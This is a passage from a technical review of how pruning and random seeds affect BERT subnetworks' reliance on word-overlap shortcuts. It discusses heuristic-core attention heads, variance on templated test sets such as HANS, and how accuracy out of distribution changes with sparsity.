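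The nine heads also appear when the search starts from the model saved just before HANS accuracy begins to rise. Bhaskar and colleagues propose that fine-tuning first produces this heuristic core, which computes simple features such as word overlap, and that the model generalizes later by combining these features with the output of other heads.

Effective size also moved in the wrong direction for the hypothesis. When measured on MNLI, it stayed roughly flat during fine-tuning, but when measured on HANS or an equal mix of the two, it rose steeply as the model generalized.

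Part of that rise comes from how a match is defined. Early in fine-tuning, the full model gets almost none of the HANS non-entailments right, so a small subnetwork that also fails on them counts as a match. Once the full model scores 86.7% on subject–object swaps, a matching subnetwork has to score at least 83.7%. But the hypothesis also implies that a small subnetwork should match the full model at the end of fine-tuning, and Bhaskar and colleagues found none above 30% sparsity that generalized as well.

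The count includes only subnetworks that the search found, and the search optimizes agreement on MNLI. Liu and colleagues found much sparser subnetworks that did well on HANS, although masking individual weights may create behaviour that the full model lacked. Effective size is therefore an upper bound, and a small subnetwork that generalizes could exist without an MNLI-based search finding it.

If Bhaskar and colleagues' account is right, subnetworks with different HANS scores share their early, shallow features and differ in how they use them, so their rules are only partly different.

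### What happens without the core heads

The table gives the full BERT model's accuracy after Bhaskar and colleagues removed five of the nine core heads one at a time, and three of them together.

| Removed from the full model | MNLI (%) | Subject–object swap (%) | Preposition (%) | Clause under "if" (%) | Clause under a verb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
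| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| The heads above from layers 2, 3 and 4 together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

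Removing head 0 in layer 4 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on MNLI and by 41.3 points on swaps. Removing three core heads together lowers it by 2.9 points on MNLI and by 83.1 points on swaps, leaving 36 of the 1,000 swap examples correct. A small change to the network can therefore remove most of its ability on a subcase while hardly affecting its ordinary test score.

Removing the heuristic core does not make the model more robust, because its heads are useful for more than the shortcut. They match words between the two sentences, and a network needs those matches to reject a subject–object swap. It has to connect the two mentions of each noun before it can compare their roles.

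Bhaskar and colleagues describe the combined loss as larger than the sum of the separate losses. That is true for swaps (83.1 against 75.8 points) and narrowly true for prepositions (62.4 against 59.9), but for "if" clauses the combined loss is smaller (12.9 against 21.1). On MNLI, removing the three heads one at a time changes accuracy by +0.1, +0.2 and −0.4 points, but removing all three lowers it by 2.9. The heads seem to be redundant on ordinary sentences, so that removing any one of them has little effect while the others remain.

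The two heads in the upper layers behave differently from those in layers 2 to 4. Removing either one lowers MNLI accuracy by about 2 points and raises accuracy on "if" clauses. These two may implement the shortcut more directly, while the lower heads may provide information that both the shortcut and its correction depend on.

Results are broadly similar for other models and tasks. The QQP subnetworks share eight heads, five of which also belong to the MNLI core. Removing head 0 in layer 4 of the QQP model lowers accuracy by 1.0 point on QQP and from 14.8% to 3.3% on the PAWS non-paraphrases. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may have detected repeated words even before fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, 11 heads appear in every subnetwork, and removing one in layer 6 leaves MNLI accuracy unchanged but lowers accuracy on the preposition subcase by 19.3 points.

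The results for GPT-2 are less consistent. Twelve heads appear in every subnetwork. Removing one of them, in layer 5, raises accuracy on "if" clauses from 47.4% to 57.6%, while removing one in layer 1 instead lowers it to 34.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues think GPT-2 may have learned shortcuts for predicting "contradiction" as well as "entailment".

### Why the pruning seed might matter

The core explains what the subnetworks have in common. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the differences between them to "counter-heuristic" heads, which some subnetworks keep and others lose. The explanation of how a random seed could produce those differences is inferred from their figures, and no experiment has tested it directly.

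At 50% sparsity, about 72 heads survive. Nine of these are the core heads, and the other 63 can be chosen from the remaining 135 in about 2 × 10³⁹ ways. Removing one of those 135 heads from the full model lowers MNLI accuracy by about 0.1 points on average. Because this effect is so small, random noise in the search can determine which of them stay, and accuracy on HANS will vary if some of them affect it.

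A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Assume that each of the 135 heads survives with probability one half, independently of the others, and that their effects on accuracy simply add up. If keeping head $h$ changes accuracy by $u_h$ points, the standard deviation across seeds is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_h u_h^2} \approx 5.8\,u$$

where $u$ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the effects. For MNLI, $u = 0.1$ gives a spread of 0.6 points, close to the 0.4 points measured for RoBERTa's subnetworks. For "if" clauses, the spread of roughly 14 points estimated earlier for BERT would need $u$ to be about 2.4.

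The published average effect on "if" clauses is only 0.5 points, which is consistent with the explanation because large gains and large losses cancel in an average. But the explanation then requires that some heads outside the core have much larger effects than the average, or that heads depend on one another so strongly that adding up single effects is misleading. Removing three core heads together shows that such dependence exists.

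Survival outside the nine core heads is also not purely random. If it were, the rank correlation between survival at 50% and 70% would be about 0.2. The measured value is 0.82, so some of these heads are clearly more likely to survive the search than others. Chance can affect only the heads near the cutoff, and because they are fewer, each would need a larger effect to produce the same spread.

A small effect on MNLI accuracy also doesn't make a head interchangeable. Seven of the nine core heads change MNLI accuracy by 0.4 points or less when removed alone, yet the search keeps all of them every time. They presumably become important once the heads that could replace them are gone. The same may be true of many heads outside the core. The differences in masks between seeds are therefore better evidence for the role of chance than the 0.1-point average is.

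A direct test would be to swap the heads on which two subnetworks with opposite strengths, such as 5 and 8, differ, one at a time or in small groups. If swapping a few heads transferred most of the difference in HANS accuracy from one subnetwork to the other, the explanation would have much stronger support.

### When masks agree across seeds

If masks are unstable because some heads rank almost equally, a method that ranks parts more clearly should produce similar masks across runs. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* allows a partial check because it applied two pruning methods to BERT models fine-tuned with the same five seeds.

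Anna Rogers, one of the researchers, reports in an article of the same title, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, that about 70% of the heads had a standard deviation of survival between 0.45 and 0.55 under the structured method. Survival is either 0 or 1, so a standard deviation in that range over five runs means that a head survived in some runs but not in others.

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. The share of weights that survived it in each head or feed-forward layer varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. According to Rogers, this is because the size of a weight depends mainly on pretraining. All five models started from the same pretrained BERT, so their weights rank in much the same order by size whatever the fine-tuning seed.

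This fits the inference about near-ties. Small differences between the fine-tuned models can reorder heads whose importance scores are nearly equal. Pretraining has already spread out the sizes of the weights, and fine-tuning changes their order much less.

Magnitude masks may still agree less than they appear to. Two masks can each keep 55% of a head's weights but keep different ones, so a stable share doesn't prove that the masks overlap. The runs also differ in their fine-tuning seed, not their pruning seed. Magnitude pruning of a fixed model without retraining involves no random choice, so it returns the same subnetwork every time. This removes the variation due to the pruning seed but doesn't improve the subnetwork's performance on HANS.

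Without OOD tests, the study can show that some methods give more stable masks than others, but not that stable masks lead to stable OOD accuracy. Different masks don't necessarily mean different computations, since several heads may do the same job. After retraining, randomly chosen sets of heads and feed-forward layers mostly performed about as well as those chosen by importance. Rogers suggests that either most parts are redundant or they differ in ways the importance scores miss. Testing on HANS might have helped distinguish these explanations.

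### Limits of the evidence from heads

Part of the evidence for a heuristic core comes from attention patterns. Four of the core's nine heads attend mainly between words that occur in both sentences. Others attend to the previous word, the next word or the separator, a special marker between the two sentences. These patterns are consistent with shallow features, but they show only which positions a head reads from, not what information it copies or how later layers use it.

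*When BERT Plays the Lottery* gives a reason for caution. It sorted attention patterns into five types, only one of which could plausibly carry complex linguistic information. The correlation between a head having this type of pattern and surviving pruning in all five runs was 0.015, or 0.025 after correcting for the size of the vectors that the head reads. A head's attention pattern is evidently a poor predictor of whether pruning will keep it.

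Removing heads is stronger evidence because it measures an effect on the model's answers. But it can't distinguish a head that compares word order from one that supplies information for the comparison, since removing either would cause a large loss on swaps. Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace the full computation from the input words to the label, so the counter-heuristic heads are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the spread.

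The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from English sentence-pair classification and models with fewer than 150 million parameters. A different fine-tuning seed might produce a core with different heads. Bhaskar and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to models with 7 billion parameters or more, which may generalize differently.

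## The view that the test sets exaggerate the differences

One template generates all 1,000 sentence pairs in a HANS subcase. A network that gets one pair wrong will probably get many others wrong for the same reason, so a small difference between two networks can change hundreds of answers. On this view, a 40-point gap between subnetworks is repeatable, but its size depends more on how researchers built the test set than on how much the networks differ.

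### Splitting the variance in two

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) tested this suspicion quantitatively in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They fine-tuned eight unpruned models, including BERT, ten times each with different seeds and scored them on 15 test sets. The training data combined MNLI with SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind.

For each example $i$, let $C_i$ be 1 if a network classifies it correctly and 0 if not, so that $C_i$ varies with the seed. Accuracy $A$ on $N$ examples is the average of the $C_i$. Its variance is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, counting each example's pairing with itself, divided by $N^2$:

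$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first term, the independent part, comes from the instability of single predictions. If a share $p_i$ of the networks gets example $i$ right, then $\mathrm{Var}(C_i) = p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/4, so the whole term is at most $1/(4N)$ and shrinks as the test set grows. The second term is positive when networks that get one example right also tend to get others right. The number of pairs grows roughly as $N^2$, so dividing by $N^2$ doesn't make this term vanish.

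The table gives the results for BERT-base. Each part is the square root of one of the two terms, so the squares of the parts add up to the square of the total, apart from rounding.

| Test set | Examples | Total std. dev. (points) | Independent part | Covariance part | Normalized deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
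| EQUATE, natural | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 10.95 |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 | 13.17 |
| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 13.65 |

On HANS, the total variance is 1.51² = 2.28 and the independent part is 0.10² = 0.01, so covariance makes up more than 99% of the total. On MNLI, covariance makes up about 44% of the total variance.

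Individual predictions are about equally stable on HANS and MNLI. Multiplying the independent variance by $N$ gives the average variance of one prediction, which is about 0.03 on both sets (a coin toss would have 0.25). But predictions move together more on HANS, where the figures imply an average correlation of about 0.008 between two examples, compared with 0.0001 on MNLI. With 30,000 examples, even this weak correlation raises the variance of HANS accuracy by a factor of about 230, so the accuracy varies as much as it would on about 130 independent examples.

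The last column adjusts for the size of the test set. If predictions were independent, the standard deviation would fall with the square root of the number of examples, so Zhou and colleagues multiply each standard deviation by that square root and divide by the same product for MNLI. For BERT-base, the resulting ratio is about 11 on HANS. Larger models don't remove the problem, since the ratio for RoBERTa-large is 10 on HANS and 27 on the numerical stress test.

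The same reasoning applies to pruned networks, although Zhou and colleagues did not test any. If predictions on a subcase of 1,000 examples were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at most about 1.6 points. Bhaskar and colleagues' RoBERTa subnetworks had standard deviations of 8.9 to 12.2 points on four such subcases, so covariance between predictions must account for at least 96% of the variance.

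### Why one template's examples flip together

HANS examples from one template share a sentence structure and use nouns and verbs from a small vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS predictions during training, with the examples in template order, and the strong correlations formed clear blocks. The same plot for MNLI had no clear blocks.

A simple model shows how this can magnify a small difference. Suppose network $s$ gets example $i$ right when its margin $t_s + e_i$ is above zero. The number $t_s$ is the network's general leaning on that template, and $e_i$ depends on the particular words. If the $e_i$ follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the network's accuracy on the template is

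$$A_s = \Phi(t_s/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two networks with leanings of −0.5 and +0.5. On varied examples, with $\sigma = 10$, they score 48% and 52%. On near-identical examples, with $\sigma = 1$, they score 31% and 69%. The difference between the networks is the same in both cases, but the gap in accuracy grows from 4 points to 38.

Training curves give this view some support. Zhou and colleagues saved each network every 500 training steps and found that accuracy on the numerical stress test could change dramatically between consecutive saves, while accuracy on MNLI barely moved. A network probably doesn't learn a rule and lose it within 500 steps. The jumps are easier to explain if the network's leaning toward one answer stays close to zero, so that small changes can reverse it.

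Generating more examples from the same templates would not help. Suppose a test set has $K$ templates with $n$ examples each, predictions have an average variance $v$, and two examples have correlation $\rho$ if they share a template and zero if they don't. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{v}{K}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, the variance approaches $v\rho/K$. For one template with $v = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.2$, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 lowers the standard deviation only from 22.8 points to 22.4. Adding templates does reduce it, as long as networks respond to the new templates independently.

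Zhou and colleagues' reading-comprehension results show the same effect in real data. Both of their OOD sets add misleading sentences to passages from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. AddOneSent uses one misleading sentence per question, while AddSent can include several versions of the same question with different misleading sentences. AddSent is about twice as large (3,560 questions against 1,787), and the independent part of its spread is smaller (0.33 points against 0.44). But the covariance part is larger (0.43 against 0.13), so the larger set has the larger total spread (0.57 against 0.48).

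### Synthetic and natural test sets

If repetitive construction causes the spread, test sets with more varied sentences should show less of it. The EQUATE tests allow a comparison within one subject, reasoning about quantities. The synthetic part has a standard deviation of 3.47 points, and the natural part, which comes from real-world text, has one of 0.66. The natural part is also a sixth the size, so independent noise alone would make its results vary more. SNLI-hard leaves out the SNLI examples whose wording reveals the label, but still consists of text that people wrote. Its standard deviation is 0.40, and its normalized deviation is slightly below that of MNLI.

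The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the table suggests. EQUATE's synthetic part includes the numerical stress test, so the two largest spreads are mostly the same result. (Zhou and colleagues give 3.29 instead of 3.47 for the synthetic part in another table.) Some synthetic sets are also stable. Break-NLI, which swaps single words in SNLI-style sentences, has a standard deviation of 0.38 points, and BERT gets 95.5% of it right. Two stress tests alter MNLI sentences by rule. The one that changes their length has a standard deviation of 0.34 points, and the one that adds spelling errors has 0.28.

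These exceptions fit the margin model. Break-NLI is easy enough that nearly every margin is well above zero, and the altered MNLI sentences keep the variety of the originals. The spread seems to be wide only when the examples are repetitive and the networks' margins on them are near zero.

### One average over thirty subcases

The spread on HANS as a whole looks modest. Zhou and colleagues' ten BERT networks scored within about 4 points of each other, with a standard deviation of 1.51 points. On subject–object swaps alone, McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT had a standard deviation of 17 points. Different training data may explain part of the gap, but averaging over all of HANS explains most of it.

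Each of the 30 subcases has one thirtieth of the weight, so a standard deviation of 17 points on swaps would, on its own, give the overall score a standard deviation of only 0.57 points. The five least stable subcases have standard deviations of roughly 15 points. Together they would give the overall score a standard deviation of 1.1 points if they varied independently and 2.5 if they rose and fell together. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 1.51 lies between those values. Some changes also cancel out, because a network that leans more towards "non-entailment" gains on one half of HANS and may lose on the other.

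The subcases therefore show differences that the overall score does not, but each subcase provides very little independent information. Mean accuracy on swaps is 19%, so the variance of a single prediction is at most 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154. Dividing that by the squared standard deviation between networks, 0.17² = 0.029, gives 5.3. The 1,000 swaps thus produce as much variation between networks as about five independent examples would. For the RoBERTa subnetworks, the equivalent is about 15 examples. This is the best argument for the exaggeration view, because few people would draw strong conclusions from a 40-point gap on a test with five or even 15 questions.

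### Is variation between runs harmless?

A related argument is that most variation between training runs is noise from the choice of test examples. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the standard deviation across all copies was 0.149 points.

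Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Picking the best copy would therefore have gained almost nothing on new images. If all errors were independent, the copies' accuracies would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which is almost exactly the measured value.

To estimate how much the copies differ on the whole population of images, Jordan subtracts the independent part from the total variance and multiplies the result by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. Apart from that factor, this is Zhou and colleagues' covariance term. The estimated standard deviation is 0.033 points, so the copies were nearly equal in quality. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeats the finding with a much faster training method, using 10,000 runs per setting.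 The variance in underlying quality was at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

The result also holds for some language models. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, and found that accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but estimated underlying accuracy had one of only 0.21. BERT-large was an exception, with standard deviations of 2.24 and 2.08 points, because its fine-tuning is unstable.

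Jordan also proves that some noise of this kind is unavoidable when the runs are calibrated as a group, so that, for example, 30% of the images that 30% of the runs label "cat" are cats. If there are two classes and the runs don't differ in underlying quality, the variance in accuracy on $n$ test examples is then about the error rate divided by $2n$. For BERT on HANS, with an average error of 37.7%, that would be a standard deviation of 0.25 points, a sixth of what Zhou and colleagues measured. But calibration clearly fails on HANS swaps, where most networks answer "entailment" and are always wrong when they do.

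The argument does not cover shifted test data, as Jordan's own results make clear. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of a larger classifier on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and estimated how much their underlying accuracy varied on several test sets:

| Test set | Relation to the training data | Estimated std. dev. of underlying accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | same source | 0.034 |
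| ImageNet-V2 | new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | shifted | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | shifted | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | shifted (drawings) | 0.257 |

These spreads are much smaller than those on HANS, but they show that shifted data can separate networks without HANS's repeated sentence templates. The differences are also specific to the type of image. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was somewhat related to accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also has many sketch-like pictures ($R^2 = 0.14$), but not to accuracy on ObjectNet ($R^2 = 0.001$). Jordan leaves open why shifted data have this effect.

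### A shared rule also produces covariance

Zhou and colleagues interpret high covariance as a sign that test examples resemble each other too closely. Jordan instead interprets nearly the same quantity as the part of the variation that reflects real differences between networks and would reappear on a fresh test set. Both interpretations are correct for HANS. The networks differ on the sentences that its templates generate, but those sentences are a narrow and artificial population.

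The decomposition therefore can't show whether the networks follow different rules. Suppose a fraction $q$ of them uses word order and gets every swap right, while the rest use word overlap and get every swap wrong. Every pair of swaps then has covariance $q(1-q)$, and covariance makes up almost all of the variance. This would be true even if the 1,000 swaps had no words or sentence structure in common, because each network applies the same rule to all of them. A covariance share of 99% could thus come from near-identical examples or from networks following different rules.

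Repetitive templates also don't create a spread by themselves. ESIM, an older type of network, averages 49.9% on HANS with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Answering "entailment" every time scores 50%, so all ten runs probably follow the shortcut. BERT's scores vary ten times as much on the same sentences. The difference must come from the networks, although ESIM's runs could be stable either because they follow a fixed rule or because they lean so strongly toward one answer that differences between runs rarely change it.

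Zhou and colleagues' example of a highly correlated pair is awkward for one simple version of the exaggeration view, in which networks differ only in how readily they answer "entailment":

- "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer".
- "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail "The senators supported the manager".

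Answering "entailment" more readily would help on the first example and hurt on the second, so the covariance between getting one right and getting the other right should be negative. Instead it is 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, which means five networks got both right and five got both wrong. But this is one pair picked from about 450 million. Two unrelated examples that each come out right half the time would match in all ten runs about one time in a thousand, so a few perfect matches are weak evidence.

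Agreement on single examples is better evidence, because covariance doesn't inflate it. With two labels, the chance that two randomly chosen networks disagree on example $i$ is $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging this over a test set measures the instability of single predictions, whether or not they flip together. The share of labels on which two of Sellam and colleagues' networks agree can be compared between HANS and MNLI:

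| Test set | Same pretrained copy (%) | Different pretrained copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| HANS, non-entailment only | 88.3 | 81.9 |

Networks from different pretrained copies disagree on 9.9% of MNLI examples and 18.1% of the HANS non-entailments. Changing the pretraining seed also reduces agreement more on the non-entailments (6.4 points) than on MNLI (3.5 points). The repetition in HANS can't explain these differences between the test sets, so the networks are less alike on sentences where the shortcut fails.

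But the increase is less than twofold, while the spread in accuracy grows far more. Sellam and colleagues found that accuracy on the same non-entailments varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. The networks probably do differ more on these sentences, with correlations between examples magnifying the difference. Agreement rates also don't show why two networks disagree. The networks may follow different rules or weigh the same evidence slightly differently.

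### Tests that would separate the two views

Evidence from outside HANS is more useful here because HANS's templates can't affect it. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared the internal activations of McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies on MNLI sentences. It used the copy with the best accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS's lexical-overlap part as a reference and measured how far every other copy's activations were from that copy's. One of its measures is the mismatch that remains after rotating one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible.

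Pairs of copies whose activations were further apart also tended to differ more in HANS accuracy. The rank correlation, averaged over the 12 layers, was between 0.46 and 0.57 depending on the measure. Whatever makes the copies differ on HANS therefore also partly shows in their activations on ordinary sentences, which is hard to explain if the spread in accuracy is only an artefact of the HANS templates.

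Ding and colleagues also tried this approach on two other stress tests, using 100 smaller BERT models with varied pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. It worked poorly, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 for antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 for numerical reasoning. The differences on the numerical test, where Zhou and colleagues found the widest spread for BERT-base, may be shallower than those on HANS. But Ding and colleagues note that accuracy varied less in this experiment and that changing both seeds at once may have made the differences harder to detect.

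Even if the correlation were strong, the subnetworks could still differ only in degree, because a slightly different leaning also changes the activations. The decisive test would be to score the same subnetworks on the HANS swaps and on about 1,000 other non-entailments in which the hypothesis reverses who did what to whom. Researchers would collect these from many writers, with different topics, lengths and sentence structures.

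If the subnetworks follow different rules, those that do well on HANS swaps should also do well on the new sentences, and their accuracies should still differ by many points. If HANS exaggerates small differences, the spread should shrink towards the 1.6 points that independent predictions allow, and the ranking should mostly disappear. Randomly splitting the existing swaps, as Jordan split the CIFAR-10 images, would not work because both halves would come from the same template.

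Existing results give only hints, and they conflict. Subnetwork 8 does relatively well on both swaps and prepositions, two templates on which the same shortcut fails, which suggests that the subnetworks follow different rules. Juneja and colleagues' two clusters differ by 20 points on HANS but by only about 1 point on the more varied PAWS sentences. If the clusters reflect the same shortcut on PAWS, this suggests that HANS exaggerates the difference.

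The new test would need more than 12 subnetworks, because with 12 a rank correlation must reach about 0.6 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50, a correlation of about 0.3 is enough. Finding 50 subnetworks would take about 75 hours on one graphics card.

An easier check needs no new sentences. For each HANS pair, researchers could record the margin by which a subnetwork's chosen answer outscores the alternatives, as well as whether it is right, and compare these margins with the same subnetwork's margins on MNLI. If most subnetworks have margins near zero on swaps, small differences between them would be enough to explain the spread in accuracy. Large margins in opposite directions would be much harder to explain this way.

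## What sparsity does to the average and to the spread

Most of the comparisons so far fix sparsity, usually by pruning half the attention heads. Changing sparsity affects both the subnetworks' average OOD accuracy and the spread around it, but published results conflict on how. Du and colleagues find that pruning lowers average OOD accuracy, while Liu and colleagues find subnetworks that match or beat the full model. The spread across pruning seeds almost disappears at high sparsity in BERT but grows in GPT-2.

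### HANS accuracy falls before MNLI accuracy

Du and colleagues used magnitude pruning, with sparsity counted over all of BERT's parameters. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Sparsity | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | HANS non-entailments, if all entailments are right (%) | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2 | 59.8 | 19.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 84.4 | 55.5 | 11.0 | 1.182 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 9.4 | 1.204 |
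| 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 5.6 | 1.266 |
| 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 4.4 | 1.249 |

The fourth column, $2H - 100$, is the lowest possible accuracy on the non-entailments given overall HANS accuracy $H$, because half of HANS consists of entailments. The true value is close to this minimum when a network gets nearly all entailments right. In that case, pruning 70% of the parameters cuts accuracy on the non-entailments from about 20% to about 4%, while MNLI accuracy falls by only 2.4 points.

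More than half of the drop in HANS accuracy appears at 20% sparsity, where MNLI accuracy is slightly higher than before pruning. Du and colleagues give no standard deviations, but Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.51 points on HANS across ten unpruned BERT networks. With that spread, the difference between two three-run means has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The initial fall of 4.3 points is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but the later differences between neighbouring rows could easily be noise.

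The last column is a ratio that Du and colleagues use to compare losses in and out of distribution. They first express the gap between the two accuracies as a share of ID accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{OOD}}}{A_{\text{ID}}}$$

Relative bias is the pruned network's $\Delta$ divided by the full model's. At 60% sparsity, for example, it is

$$\frac{(83.4 - 52.8)/83.4}{(84.2 - 59.8)/84.2} = \frac{0.367}{0.290} = 1.27$$

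A value above 1 means that the gap has widened relative to ID accuracy. The ratio is misleading once ID accuracy also falls. For example, it improves slightly between 60% and 70% sparsity, although both accuracies get worse. A network that guesses at random would score 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, for a relative bias of about −1.7, so the ratio would rank it as the least biased network.

The results on paraphrases are similar. From 0% to 70% sparsity, accuracy falls from 90.9% to 89.5% on QQP, from 48.9% to 45.4% on the PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, and from 34.7% to 30.7% on the PAWS pairs from Quora. Always answering "paraphrase" would score 44.2% and 28.2% on the two PAWS test sets, so the pruned networks have lost most of the full model's small advantage over that strategy.

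The third task is fact-checking on FEVER, where a model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. The two OOD versions of FEVER remove hints about the answer from the claim's wording. Accuracy falls by 2.3 points on one and 1.2 on the other, but this is weak evidence because each version has only 712 examples.

Removing whole heads lowers HANS accuracy more per weight removed than magnitude pruning does. Du and colleagues made three versions of BERT, each with 28 of its 144 heads removed. MNLI accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the full model's, but HANS accuracy fell to between 53.7% and 55.5%. Magnitude pruning had to remove about four times as many weights to bring HANS accuracy down to 55.5%.

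Small networks that were never pruned can also score low on HANS. Du and colleagues tested a six-layer BERT, pretrained from scratch at that size. It has 66 million parameters, about as many as the full model keeps at 40% sparsity. It scored 81.6% on MNLI and 52.2% on HANS, worse than the pruned network on both. Part of the decline may therefore come from using a smaller network, whether or not it was made by pruning.

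### The examples that pruning affects

The loss is also uneven within ordinary test data. Gururangan and colleagues divided MNLI's development set into easy examples, which a simple classifier can label from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it can't. At 40% sparsity, Du and colleagues' networks got 91.0% of the easy examples and 74.9% of the hard ones right, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% sparsity, the gap was 22.7.

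Du and colleagues conclude that pruned networks overfit the shortcuts. The widening gap fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if pruning did general damage, because a damaged network first loses the examples it barely gets right. The upper figure also comes from a sparsity at which the networks perform poorly anyway. Du and colleagues stopped their main table at 70% because training became unstable beyond that.

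They also found that a network's response to pruning helps identify the hard examples. They recorded each example's loss at five sparsity levels and labelled an example easy if its loss varied little. These labels matched the original division for 82.8% of the examples.

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied the examples on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree. They trained 30 networks at each setting and took a majority vote on each example. If the pruned and unpruned networks' votes differ, the example is a "pruned identified exemplar", or PIE, a term Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019.

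The study covered BERT and an older recurrent network (BiLSTM), eight pruning methods and four datasets, for a total of 9,840 training runs. For BERT on SNLI, magnitude pruning with retraining gave these shares:

| Sparsity | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test examples that are PIEs | 3% | 6% | 12% | 16% | 66% |

We would expect the last figure if the pruned networks gave every pair the same label, because SNLI's three labels are about equally common. The share of PIEs on SNLI also varies with the pruning method, from 8% to 32% across the eight methods at 70% sparsity.

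Tropeano and colleagues report that pruning lowers accuracy much more on PIEs than on the whole test set. Much of this follows from the definition. On examples that aren't PIEs, the two votes agree, so pruning can't change the vote's accuracy there, and the whole loss must fall on the PIEs. If 3% of examples are PIEs and the vote's overall accuracy drops by 1 point, its accuracy on the PIEs drops by about 33 points. Tropeano and colleagues plot the accuracy of single networks instead of the vote, so the relation is only approximate, but selecting examples where the votes disagree still concentrates the loss on PIEs.

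The recurrent network's results suggest that some PIEs have little to do with missing weights. With the same pruning method on SNLI, its PIEs stay at 5% or 6% of examples from 20% to 70% sparsity. A useful baseline would be the share of examples on which two groups of 30 unpruned networks disagree after equally long training.

Tropeano and colleagues scored each training example by how far a network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label early in training. In BERT, up to 80–100% of the highest-scoring examples were PIEs. Pairs that contradict a shortcut would presumably score high too, but the study used only ordinary test sets, so it doesn't show whether the PIEs include such pairs. On SNLI, PIEs were at most about 3% harder to read and 2% longer than the average example, so readability and length do little to identify them.

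The vote also cancels most of the variation between seeds, so PIEs show how pruning changes the typical network's answers but don't measure the spread.

### What Liu and colleagues' searches had to work with

Liu and colleagues report robust subnetworks at up to about 70% sparsity in the encoder weights. This result combines searches that used very different amounts of information about the shortcut, so it may not contradict Du and colleagues, although it seems to.

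With an ordinary training loss, networks pruned by magnitude or with learned masks scored slightly higher than the full model on HANS and PAWS. Liu and colleagues suggest that pruning may have removed some parameters related to the shortcut. The two studies directly disagree only on this point, since Du and colleagues' networks lose accuracy on HANS from the start.

Training length may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the full model for three passes through MNLI, then ran the pruning for five more, so their subnetworks had eight passes of optimisation. HANS accuracy tends to keep rising after MNLI accuracy has levelled off. Du and colleagues gave every network five passes, which left the pruned ones less time to train at their final size. Each design therefore favours the result it produced. Training Liu and colleagues' full model for eight passes would show how much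 of their gain comes from pruning.

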